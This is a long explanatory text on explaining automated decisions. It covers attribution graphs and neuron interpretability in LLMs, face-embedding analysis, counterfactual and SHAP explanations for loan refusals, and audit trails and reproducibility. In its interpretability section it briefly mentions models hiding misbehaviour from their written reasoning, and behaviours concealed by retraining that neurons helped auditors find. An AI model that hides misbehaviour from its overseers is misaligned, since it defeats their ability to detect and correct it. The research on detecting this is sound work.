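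Researchers then label the features by looking at the texts that activate each one most, and group similar features together. The arrows between features come from a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The influence of feature s on feature t is the activity of s times the weight of the connection from s to t. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with activity 3 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature with activity 2 and weight 0.4 contributes 0.8. The total of 2.3 exceeds a threshold of 1, so "say Austin" becomes active. Without "Texas", the total would be 0.8 and "say Austin" would stay at zero.

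Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a pruning program keeps only the features and arrows with the most influence on the output. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the features and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows.

A graph of the copy is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by suppressing or boosting a group of features in the original and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

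### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". The model could have memorized the link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features then combine with features for "say a capital" to activate "say Austin".

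The tests on the original model supported this. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named another state's capital. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model continued with something other than a capital. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the California features. Replacing the Texas features with these in the Dallas prompt changed the answer to "Sacramento".

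The answer "Austin" alone doesn't show that the model went through Texas. The swap is good evidence that it did, because changing the middle step changed the answer in the predicted way. But the graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, a memorized shortcut that contributed to the answer along with the two-step route. Saying that the model worked out the state first is therefore true but incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined.

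The method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Even in these examples, they say, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reports that people needed a few hours to understand a graph, even for prompts of only tens of words. A loan file with three months of bank statements is far longer, and a lender can't choose to explain only the refusals that are easy to trace.

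Fixing the attention shares also limits what a graph can explain about a credit decision. In the earlier loan file, where "arrears" had a 73% share, a graph could show what the model did with the information from that token, but not why the share was 73%. An applicant may most want to know why her arrears counted for so much more than her salary.

### Are neurons readable after all?

In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for making attribution graphs of models with published weights (Anthropic, 2025). Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath later introduced a set of replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations. The larger change since then is that some researchers now think the substitute model is unnecessary.

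In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits directly through a model's neurons. They found that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders and re-express a model's internal values as a small number of active features. If neurons do equally well, researchers can skip the imperfect copy of the model and its error terms.

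In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread their evidence for superposition. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this to a V shape that both contain, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. He also reports that almost no neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret, but that 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to its architecture, with no change in its size or training data.

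His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) then measured an LLM's neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* and found them sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable. The sparsity test keeps only the most active neurons for each token and sets the others to zero. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports that keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, but objects that these figures came from a single model. The same test on 23 open models gave mixed results. In Google's Gemma 3 family, larger models were sparser but harder to follow by this measure. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold.

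Anthropic researchers have partly returned to using neurons to interpret models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

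This last result limits how much readable neurons can help a refused applicant. Even when we know what each neuron contributes, somebody still has to work out how thousands of contributions combined to produce one "refuse". *Media Monitor* also reports doubts from two researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's optimism if most neurons are readable but hardly anybody yet understands how they work together.

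### What a face embedding contains

Face-recognition networks also learn things that are hard to guess from their design. The triplet loss rewards FaceNet for giving two photographs of the same person similar embeddings, whether the head faces forwards or sideways, so one could reasonably expect the embedding to contain little besides the person's identity.

Parde, Castillo and colleagues tested this in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image* (2016). They trained simple classifiers on the embeddings from two face-recognition networks. The classifiers predicted with surprising accuracy how far a head was turned or tilted, and whether the image was a photograph or a video frame. The team also mapped over 24,000 images of 500 people by their embeddings. Images at the centre were poor, with extreme angles, covered faces or low resolution, and quality rose steadily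 with distance from the centre. FaceNet discards this distance when it rescales every embedding to length one. *MagFace* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses it, with a loss that trains the length of the unscaled embedding to measure image quality.

A later study from the same group, *Closing the Gap Between Single-Unit and Neural Population Codes* (2021), compared the individual numbers in an embedding, called units, with directions, which are weighted combinations of many units. A random 3% of the units was enough to identify people accurately. Individual units revealed little about a person's sex or the camera's viewpoint, but large groups of units predicted both. Identity, sex and viewpoint lay along different sets of directions, while each unit combined information about all three.

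An embedding's units are mixed, perhaps because rotating all the embeddings together leaves every distance between them unchanged. A loss that depends only on distances therefore gives no reason for any one unit to stand for sex or pose. Even if Cammarata is right about the neurons inside a network, each number in a face-recognition network's final embedding can still be impossible to interpret on its own. These studies used convolutional networks, and newer networks may distribute the information differently.

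A classifier that can predict pose from an embedding shows that the embedding carries information about pose, but doesn't prove that pose affected a match. Carrying information is only the first of three criteria that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt for saying that a network's internal values represent something. The network must also use that information, and an intervention on the values must be able to make the network misrepresent the thing in question.

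Testing whether the software uses a direction in the embedding means changing the embedding along it. Take the two photographs from earlier, with a cosine of 0.60 and a squared distance of 0.80. Suppose that both show the same woman, facing left in one and right in the other, and that a single direction tracks pose, with values of 0.4 and −0.4 in the two embeddings. The product of these values, −0.16, is part of the cosine. Removing the direction leaves 0.76, and rescaling both embeddings to length one gives a cosine of 0.76 / 0.84, or about 0.90. The squared distance falls to about 0.19. At a threshold of 0.7, the photographs would then match, so the difference in pose explains why the software had treated them as two people. This would explain the score from inside the model, but it would leave out the operator's choice of threshold.

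### Models and systems

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this limit. "Though models may think, only systems behave," they write, and people deal with systems. They count even a language model with only a sampler added as a system, so their kind of explanation leaves out the sampler's random draw. They expect it to be even less useful where software runs the model repeatedly, combines several models or lets several AI agents interact. They see nothing that prevents causal explanations of whole systems. The field developed around models, and they suggest that a new field could study systems.

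Supporters can reply that an incomplete explanation may still be useful. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging research on a model's internals by whether it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for purposes other than interpretability itself. The criteria are how precisely a study specifies an action and how well it tests whether that action works. Claiming that findings "could inform safety research" scores low on both. The paper's examples of success include methods for correcting a fact in a model's weights without retraining the model.

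They acknowledge that such successes are rare. Most methods need access to the weights, which companies usually keep private for their most powerful models. Many studies examine only the next token, while real answers are long. In one benchmark, changing the prompt or retraining the model often controlled its output better than interpretability methods did. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, similarly found that the neurons they selected detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The neurons did help an auditor find behaviours that retraining had hidden in a model.

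Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work by breaking them down into interpretable parts. The team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal and on finding the causes of particular incidents, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Finding out why a model misbehaved in one incident is much closer to explaining a real decision than mapping the model's features in general.

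The nearest example to the loan case is *Beyond the Black Box*, by Tatsat and Shater (2025), two analysts at Barclays who used sparse autoencoders on Google's open Gemma models. In one experiment, they wrote biased sentences about loan applicants and listed the features that became active. They then built a filter that flags a text for review if too many of its active features are on the list. It flagged a sentence that called a loan high-risk because the applicant was "a single mother with irregular income", and it passed one that recommended approval because of a stable job and a good credit score.

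The evidence for the filter is thin. Tatsat and Shater report results for five sentences. The three flagged sentences had between 36% and 41% of their active features on the list, but a neutral sentence about income and debts still had 25%. They didn't compare the filter with a plain search for words such as "female". They also didn't test whether these features change a loan decision, so the experiment shows only that the model's features respond to biased language.

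Another of their experiments did include an intervention, in a task where the model rated news about companies on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They raised the activity of a feature related to credit risk, a technique called steering, and compared the model's ratings with people's. The number of "very positive" items it rated correctly rose from 654 to 953, and the number it wrongly rated "somewhat positive" fell from 769 to 473. Here the feature did affect the output, and changing it was useful.

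Tatsat and Shater wrote in their paper that banks had not yet widely adopted such methods. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) presents their work as a method for monitoring AI. But a bank that steered its model would also have to explain the steering. In one of the demonstrations, the same sentence about a company's finances got a 3 without steering and a 4 with it. Anyone explaining that 4 would need to know which feature was raised, and by how much.

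## The view that a decision is explained by what would have changed it

A lender can investigate a refusal without looking inside its model by changing one entry in the application and running the system again to see whether the answer changes. If raising the recorded monthly income from 2,300 to 2,600 turns the refusal into an approval, the refusal depended on the recorded income, however the model computed its answer. Some lawyers and computer scientists hold that such a finding explains the decision, and that an applicant usually needs no further explanation.

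### Explaining without the internals

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, started from the explanations American law already requires of people. A judge has to give reasons for a criminal sentence, but doesn't have to describe the signals between their neurons. The group, which included legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, likewise saw no need to trace every bit through an AI system. In its view, an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the result. It should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases came out differently.

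A tester can answer all three by varying the inputs. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, the tester resubmits the application with only the race changed. If the result differs, race affected the decision, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that no further information is needed for legal purposes. The lender doesn't have to reveal its trade secrets, though it may want to look for the cause in its training data. The test requires the operator to have stored the data from each decision. Unlike a doctor, who can often give her reasons months later, an AI system keeps only the records its designers arranged for it to keep.

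In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) turned the idea into a kind of explanation that a bank could send to a customer. A counterfactual explanation gives a smallest set of input changes that would have produced a different decision. In their example, a refused applicant earned £30,000 a year and would have got the loan with £45,000. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and work out what to change next time, and they argued that none of these aims requires an account of the algorithm's internal logic. The EU's highest court has since endorsed explanations that show how different data would have changed a result.

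The idea comes from philosophy. Suppose a woman trusts a stranger because he is a Capricorn, and would not trust him otherwise. His star sign explains her trust, even though it has no bearing on whether he is honest. Wachter and colleagues treat a model's output the same way. A counterfactual describes what the output depends on, not how the world works, so an extra £15,000 might get someone a loan without making her more likely to repay it.

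To find the smallest change, they search for an altered application x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, y′ is the score that would bring approval, and d measures how much has changed. The program raises λ step by step, which makes it ever more costly to miss the target score, until the score is close enough. For the distance they suggest

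d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of entry k, the typical gap between a person's value and the middle value. If this gap is £10,000 for income and two years for time in a job, a £15,000 rise in income counts as 1.5 and two more years in the job count as 1. This distance favours changing few entries, which makes the changes easier to explain in a letter. The search uses the model's gradient, the rate at which the score responds to each entry. The customer doesn't need to see inside the model, but somebody needs enough access to calculate the gradient.

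### Explaining the score and explaining the decision

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, define a counterfactual explanation without any measure of distance. A set of inputs E explains a decision c if

C(I′(E)) ≠ c

C(I′(E′)) = c, for every smaller set E′ within E

I is the case as the system received it, and I′(E) is the same case with the inputs in E set to replacement values, such as the average applicant's. C is the whole procedure that leads to a decision, including any threshold. The first line requires that changing all the inputs in E flips the decision. The second requires that changing only some of them does not, which excludes inputs that make no difference.

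The main alternative is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for one model output. SHAP, a popular method from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

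where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the model's expected output if only the inputs in S are known. In words, the program adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much the output moves when input i joins, and averages this over every possible order. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

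Lundberg and Lee showed that only SHAP's way of dividing the output into a sum of shares has three desirable properties. The shares and the starting value add up to the model's output. An absent input gets a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share does not fall. The number of combinations doubles with each extra input, so SHAP usually estimates the shares from a sample of combinations.

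An invented lender illustrates how the two kinds of explanation differ. Its model gives an ordinary applicant a 0.10 risk of default. One applicant's low income adds 0.15, the size of the loan adds 0.04 and a record of late payments adds 0.08, for a total of 0.37. Because the model is additive, each input raises the risk by the same amount regardless of the order in which the inputs are considered, so these amounts are the Shapley values.

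| Inputs set to ordinary values | Risk | If the lender refuses above 0.20 | If the lender refuses above 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | Refusal | Refusal |
| Loan size | 0.33 | Refusal | Refusal |
| Late payments | 0.29 | Refusal | Refusal |
| Loan size and late payments | 0.25 | Refusal | Refusal |
| Income | 0.22 | Refusal | Approval |
| Income and loan size | 0.18 | Approval | Approval |
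| Income and late payments | 0.14 | Approval | Approval |
| All three | 0.10 | Approval | Approval |

With a threshold of 0.20, changing the income alone doesn't bring approval. Changing it together with either the loan size or the late payments does, so the refusal has two counterfactual explanations. Changing all three also brings approval, but it doesn't count as an explanation because a smaller set is enough. With a threshold of 0.23, changing the income alone is enough, and this is the only explanation. The model and its Shapley values are the same in both columns. An applicant who receives only the three Shapley values can't tell whether a higher income would have been enough, because that depends on the threshold, which is outside the model.

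Fernández-Loría and colleagues conclude that explaining a prediction is a different task from explaining a decision, and they give two reasons why attributions serve the second task badly. One is that an input can have a large share of the score and no effect on the decision. In one of their examples, three inputs each equal 1, and the score is

A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ = 22

The system acts whenever the score is at least 1. Without A₃ the score is still 2, so the system still acts, even though A₃'s Shapley value of 10, compared with 6 each for A₁ and A₂, makes it look the most important. The system stops acting only if both A₁ and A₂ are removed.

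Their other reason is that a list of shares doesn't show how the inputs combine. This is true even if an analyst calculates Shapley values for the decision itself, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. For the invented lender, income, loan size and late payments then get shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 at the lower threshold, and 1, 0 and 0 at the higher one. The shares now depend on the threshold, but the applicant still can't tell from 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 that her income has to change along with one of the other two inputs.

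In other cases the shares don't change at all. Fernández-Loría and colleagues used records of 71,938 loans from Lending Club, a company that matched borrowers with investors. They trained a model on 70% of the loans to predict default from 12 features, then simulated a lender that refuses anyone with a risk above 23%. For one refused applicant, they allowed only the loan amount and the income to change. Setting either to the average led to approval, so there were two explanations. When they lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, approval required changing both, so there was only one explanation. The Shapley values for the decision were 0.5 and 0.5 at both thresholds, because two interchangeable inputs get equal values whether changing either one is enough or both must change. Lending Club had issued all of these loans, so the study shows how the methods behave, not why a real lender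 refused anyone.

In another of their case studies, a simulated charity uses one model to predict the chance that a household will donate and another to predict the likely amount. It multiplies the two predictions and sends letters to the 5% of households with the highest result. For one of these households, the average size of past gifts had a negative Shapley value in the model of amounts, which suggests that this feature counted against sending a letter. But the same feature appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of why the charity sent one.

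Attributions can include factors that counterfactuals leave out. At the threshold of 0.23, income is the only counterfactual explanation, although the late payments also added 0.08 to the applicant's risk. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that American lenders must give. Official guidance suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of other applicants, regardless of whether changing them would have changed the decision. An applicant may learn from such reasons what the lender held against her, which a counterfactual may leave out even if it gives her better advice for next time.

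### Which of the true answers to give

The same refusal can have many counterfactual explanations; one of the Lending Club applicants had 15. Whoever chooses among them may have an interest in which one is given. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender, Bob, who tells a refused applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had identified as male. Bob had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by his own standard he should have given her the second one.

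An auditor could catch Bob only by holding him to that standard, and Bob can choose the standard after seeing the candidate explanations. In another of their examples, the applicant is a woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. She would get the loan if she were a man earning €28,000, or if she were 31 with a permanent job and an income of €26,000. The first explanation needs fewer changes, two rather than three, but the second is closer on a common measure of distance, at 1.025 rather than 1.044. Hinns and colleagues found that even auditors with full access to the procedure find it very hard to detect such selection. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures over attempts to catch it afterwards.

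Wachter and colleagues had already warned that a counterfactual that changes an attribute such as race shows that the decision depended on it, but one that leaves the attribute unchanged does not show that it was irrelevant. Having several counterfactual explanations for a decision also makes it more complicated to challenge. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) leaves open whether a person may rely on any of them or only on the one with the smallest change.

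Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that a decision can really depend on its inputs in several ways, and that users can rank the explanations by relevance. They add that SHAP's single answer may be less stable than it looks. They simulated an advertiser that uses Facebook Likes to target people over 50, and asked why it had picked a 34-year-old who had liked 64 pages. In five runs of SHAP, only Paul McCartney's page ranked in the top three every time. Their reply addresses the complaint that several explanations are confusing, but Bob can still choose the one that suits him.

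### Changes in a life and changes in a record

A search for the smallest change can also return impossible values. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but a search using ordinary squared distance returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search raised one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With their weighted distance, only that student's exam score changed, from 18.3 to 34.9.

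Other changes are possible in principle but hard to make in practice. Barocas and colleagues give the example of an applicant who learns that she needs a higher income and finds a better-paid job, but the lender refuses her again because she has only just started it. The lender may also have retrained its model in the meantime. The choice of which change is "smallest" can be arbitrary too. An extra year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could give the same person different explanations.

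These are strong objections to using counterfactuals as advice, but they matter less when the aim is to explain a past decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a system that warns a man he has a high risk of a heart attack. If the system would not have warned a woman with the same record, his sex explains the warning, although he can't use the information to lower his risk. Wachter and colleagues make a related point about mistakes in the data. Changing one entry while holding the others fixed may not match how people's lives change, but it is a realistic way to look for errors, because a clerk can mistype an income without altering the years of employment.

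An explanation of a past decision still depends on which values are used to replace the applicant's own. One Lending Club applicant had asked for $28,000, which was $16,122 above the average loan. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced the applicant's values with averages, they found six explanations for the refusal, one of which was the loan amount alone. When they instead used the values they would expect for similar applicants whom the system approved, the only explanation left was that the applicant's income was $32,568 below the expected value. Both results are correct, but they compare the applicant with different people.

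Counterfactuals also cover only the inputs that the tester thinks of changing. For example, the text-recognition program misread one applicant's income as 2,300 instead of 2,800. A tester who varies the extracted figure might find that 2,500 would have been enough, but would not learn that 2,300 was wrong. Replacing the uploaded bank statement instead would also test the text-recognition program.

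A threshold is not normally among the inputs either. The invented applicant with a risk of 0.37 would have got her loan if the lender refused only people above 0.40, but testing changes to the entries on her form will never reveal this. Such tests can also miss discrimination. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that AI systems can reconstruct a person's gender from data such as shopping patterns. If a model does this, changing the entry for gender may not change the decision.

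### What counts as a change to a prompt

An LLM receives running text rather than separate entries like those on a loan form. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) let the tester decide whether to change single words, sentences or whole documents, such as a section of company policy. They mostly replace the chosen words with underscores to indicate to the LLM that something is missing. Deleting words can change the claim. For example, deleting "not" turns "has not missed a payment" into "has missed a payment".

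Randomness is a deeper problem, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Goethals and colleagues therefore run each version of a prompt many times and look for changes that move an overall score past a chosen threshold. They ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times on GPT-2, an early LLM, and a second program rated the mood of each story. Removing "horrible" raised the average rating from negative to positive, so by this measure the word explained the gloomy stories. But GPT-2 still wrote a good number of gloomy stories without it, so removing the word might not have been enough if the goal had been to make very gloomy stories rare.

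A tester could look for the parts of the loan application prompt whose removal lowers the chance of refusal from 45% to below 10%. The test would need many runs, because in only ten runs the original prompt would produce between three and six refusals about 80% of the time. Even with enough runs, the result would explain the 45% chance but not which outcome the sampler drew.

Masked text is also unlike anything that applicants write. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) instead instructs an LLM to change a whole concept in a text, using small edits that keep the text coherent. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), an LLM gives an answer, writes an edit that it predicts would reverse that answer, and then classifies the edited text to test the prediction.

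### What counts as a change to a face

The smallest change to a photograph that would alter a network's decision is often invisible to people. Wachter and colleagues recognized that their search for counterfactuals closely resembles the search for adversarial perturbations, which are tiny alterations to an image that make a network misclassify it. Images altered this way lie slightly outside the range of real photographs, and Wachter and colleagues warned that counterfactuals were not yet reliable for images. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), a paper on deepfake detectors, likewise treats a counterfactual as an attack on the detector rather than an explanation unless the change is noticeable and plausible. A suspect would learn nothing useful from a list of tiny adjustments to the 145,200 numbers that FaceNet receives.

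Researchers have tried changing several larger units. *Beyond Spatial Explanations* (Huber and Damer, 2024) altered the spatial frequencies of face images, roughly their coarse shapes and fine textures, and measured the effect on matches. These changes can affect a network's output, but most people have no words for them. *CounterFace* (2024) uses familiar attributes such as heavy makeup. It contains 11,821 pairs of synthetic faces covering 20 attributes, and an automatic check rejects faces with unnatural distortions. A tester can use these attributes to ask whether the software would still recognize the same man in makeup.

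Even a familiar attribute is hard to change on its own. Doshi-Velez and colleagues pointed out that testing a face-based security system for gender bias would require a second face that was similar in every way except gender. Somebody would have to decide whether the jaw, the eyebrows and the hair count as part of gender.

A match also depends on two photographs. Lu and colleagues define an explanation of a match as the regions that the model treats as similar in both, and of a mismatch as the regions that it treats as dissimilar. A tester could therefore edit the probe image, the custody photograph or both, and might get a different explanation each time. In a police search, the rest of the database matters too. If the software lists 200 candidates, the man in last place would have been left off if the database had contained one more person who resembled the probe image more closely than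 he did. A tester could discover this only by changing the database and leaving both photographs alone.

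## The view that the whole deployed system must be reconstructed

Many people who study accountability in computer systems treat a decision as an event with a history, in which particular software ran on particular data with particular settings and then somebody acted on the result. For them, explaining the decision means reconstructing that history, mainly from records that the system and its staff created at the time. They start from the fact that editing an input can't reveal some causes of a decision, such as a lender switching to a new model that morning or an operator marking the eyes in the wrong place on a photograph.

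### Knowing a program and knowing a run

The view relies on a distinction between a program and one run of it. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes three forms of transparency:

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
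- **Run transparency** is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

Having one form doesn't guarantee having another. When researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model in two standard software packages, comparing the results exposed coding errors that cosmologists hadn't known about. The cosmologists understood the mathematics, but the code didn't implement it correctly.

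Errors can also arise in a single run. Some telescopes hang from balloons high in the atmosphere, where cosmic rays hit their electronics and flip bits of stored data from 0 to 1 or back. An engineer could check the algorithm and every line of code without finding such an error. Similarly, the lender's rules and code may be clear, but the refusal happened because the software misread 2,800 on the bank statement as 2,300 on one occasion.

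Creel also argues that following one path through a program is not the same as understanding the program. For example, a person might be able to follow only the path that leads straight to an error message. But a bank customer who couldn't log in because a server was down needs only that path explained.

Run transparency differs slightly from operational explainability. Creel applies the term to a discovery about what a network learned, which has little to do with any one run. Google researchers made an image-recognition network produce pictures of what it associated with the word "dumbbell", and the pictures included arms, perhaps because the training photographs always showed somebody lifting the weights. Creel's definition also covers hardware and data but leaves out the people who act on the output, so run transparency could explain a candidate list but not an arrest.

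### The history behind the settings

Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) defines traceability as showing how a system worked, and also how its makers created it and for what purpose. The log of a face search might show a threshold of 0.70, but Kroll's standard would also require a record of who chose that number, when, and what they hoped to achieve. British police forces lobbied against a stricter threshold and had it reversed within about a month. The logs of later searches could show the new threshold but not the lobbying that led to it.

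According to *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), Kroll's conditions include an open design process and reproducibility. His tools include structured logs, which store events in a fixed format that software can search. Kroll also found that the tools developers have don't meet all the requirements of traceability.

A decision's history can also cross several organizations. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposes recording how data flows through all of them, including who supplied and received it, how each organization processed it and configured its systems, and what its staff did. If a credit bureau mixed up two people with the same name, the lender's log would show only that a bad credit record arrived, so finding the mistake would require the bureau's records too. Software can also use this information before a decision. If an applicant's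 income figure came from a blurred scan, for example, a lender could hold back the application until somebody had checked the figure.

A related approach, reviewability, treats an automated decision as a process that involves people as well as software and begins long before the model runs. It involves working out which records a reviewer would need for each stage. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records *from* a system, such as logs of its actions, from records *about* it, such as risk assessments, test results and staff training manuals. Software can create many of the logs automatically, but a person's reasons for an action are usually recorded only if that person writes them down. The records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to whoever reviews them.

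### What a record of one decision contains

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the aim as being able to reconstruct which components, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. For the two running examples, that would require roughly the following.

| | One face search | One loan decision by an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The original footage, the cropped probe image, and any eye positions marked by hand | The form, the bank statements, the figures that software extracted from them, and the credit bureau's reply |
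| Model version | The versions of the face detector and the embedding network | The versions of the LLM and the text-recognition program |
| Prompt | None | The complete text, including the lender's instructions and any retrieved documents |
| Settings | The threshold and the maximum length of the list | The temperature, the random seed and the debt rule |
| Stored data | Which photographs were in the database at the time | Which version of the credit policy was in force |
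| Output | The full candidate list, with scores | The LLM's text and probabilities, the parser's code and the result of the debt rule |
| Human action | Whom the operator picked or rejected, and the officer's further checks | Any changes a member of staff made, with reasons |

Retrieved documents are passages that software finds in a collection and adds to the prompt. A lender might use retrieval to select the relevant part of a long credit policy. If the software selects the wrong part, the LLM may apply a rule meant for business loans to a private customer. The random seed is the starting number from which the sampler generates its random choices, so the same seed gives the same choices.

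These records would let a reviewer distinguish most possible causes of a refusal. The reviewer can detect a misread income by comparing the bank statement with the extracted figure. If the LLM's text favours approval but the parser outputs the code for "refuse", the parser is at fault. A refusal that follows an approval by the LLM points to the debt rule. If someone reworded the prompt the week before, the reviewer can run both versions many times and compare how often each leads to a refusal.

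The candidate list needs to be complete because the chosen name alone doesn't show whether the operator accepted the software's top candidate or picked someone ranked lower. An operator who picks the man in fortieth place has rejected 39 faces that the software rated as more similar, and a defence lawyer would want to know why.

An explanation may need its own record of how it was produced. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) states that auditors must be able to reconstruct which model, data and configuration produced an *explanation*. It describes someone debugging a medical model who compares several cases but can't tell which version of the model produced the problematic results. The same problem arises if a lender uses this month's model to calculate a SHAP explanation for a loan refusal made with last month's model.

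### Why running the system again may fail

A lender can save storage by keeping only the application and running it again if the applicant complains, but this works only if everything else has stayed the same. The supplier may have replaced the model, the credit bureau may have corrected its file, and the police may have added thousands of photographs to their database. The sampler may also draw a different word if the lender didn't save the random seed.

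An LLM's answer can change even without random sampling. In September 2025, Thinking Machines, an American AI company, gave an open model called Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, at which the sampler always picks the highest-scoring token. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them said that the physicist was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City".

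The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits than this, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale. To save time, a server processes requests from many customers in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds. The answer one customer gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

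Such small differences matter only when two tokens have almost equal scores. In the earlier example, "approve" scored 2.0 and "refuse" 1.8, a gap that rounding would be very unlikely to close. But in an answer of several hundred tokens, there are many points where a near tie could occur, and one changed token can alter everything after it.

Thinking Machines solved the problem by rewriting the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix made the model slower. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

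A lender that rents a model from another company usually can't make this change itself, so it needs to save the output when it makes the decision. A later run that produces "approve" doesn't prove that the recorded "refuse" was false. The reviewer can still run the recorded prompt through the same version of the model and check how likely "refuse" was. Small rounding differences will barely affect that probability.

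### When the system takes many steps

Records matter even more for AI agents, in which an LLM works through a task in steps and uses other software along the way. A lending agent might open a bank statement, query a credit bureau, notice a missing payslip and email the applicant. An execution trace is the recorded sequence of a system's inputs, steps, tool calls and results in one run. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write the sequence as

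τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

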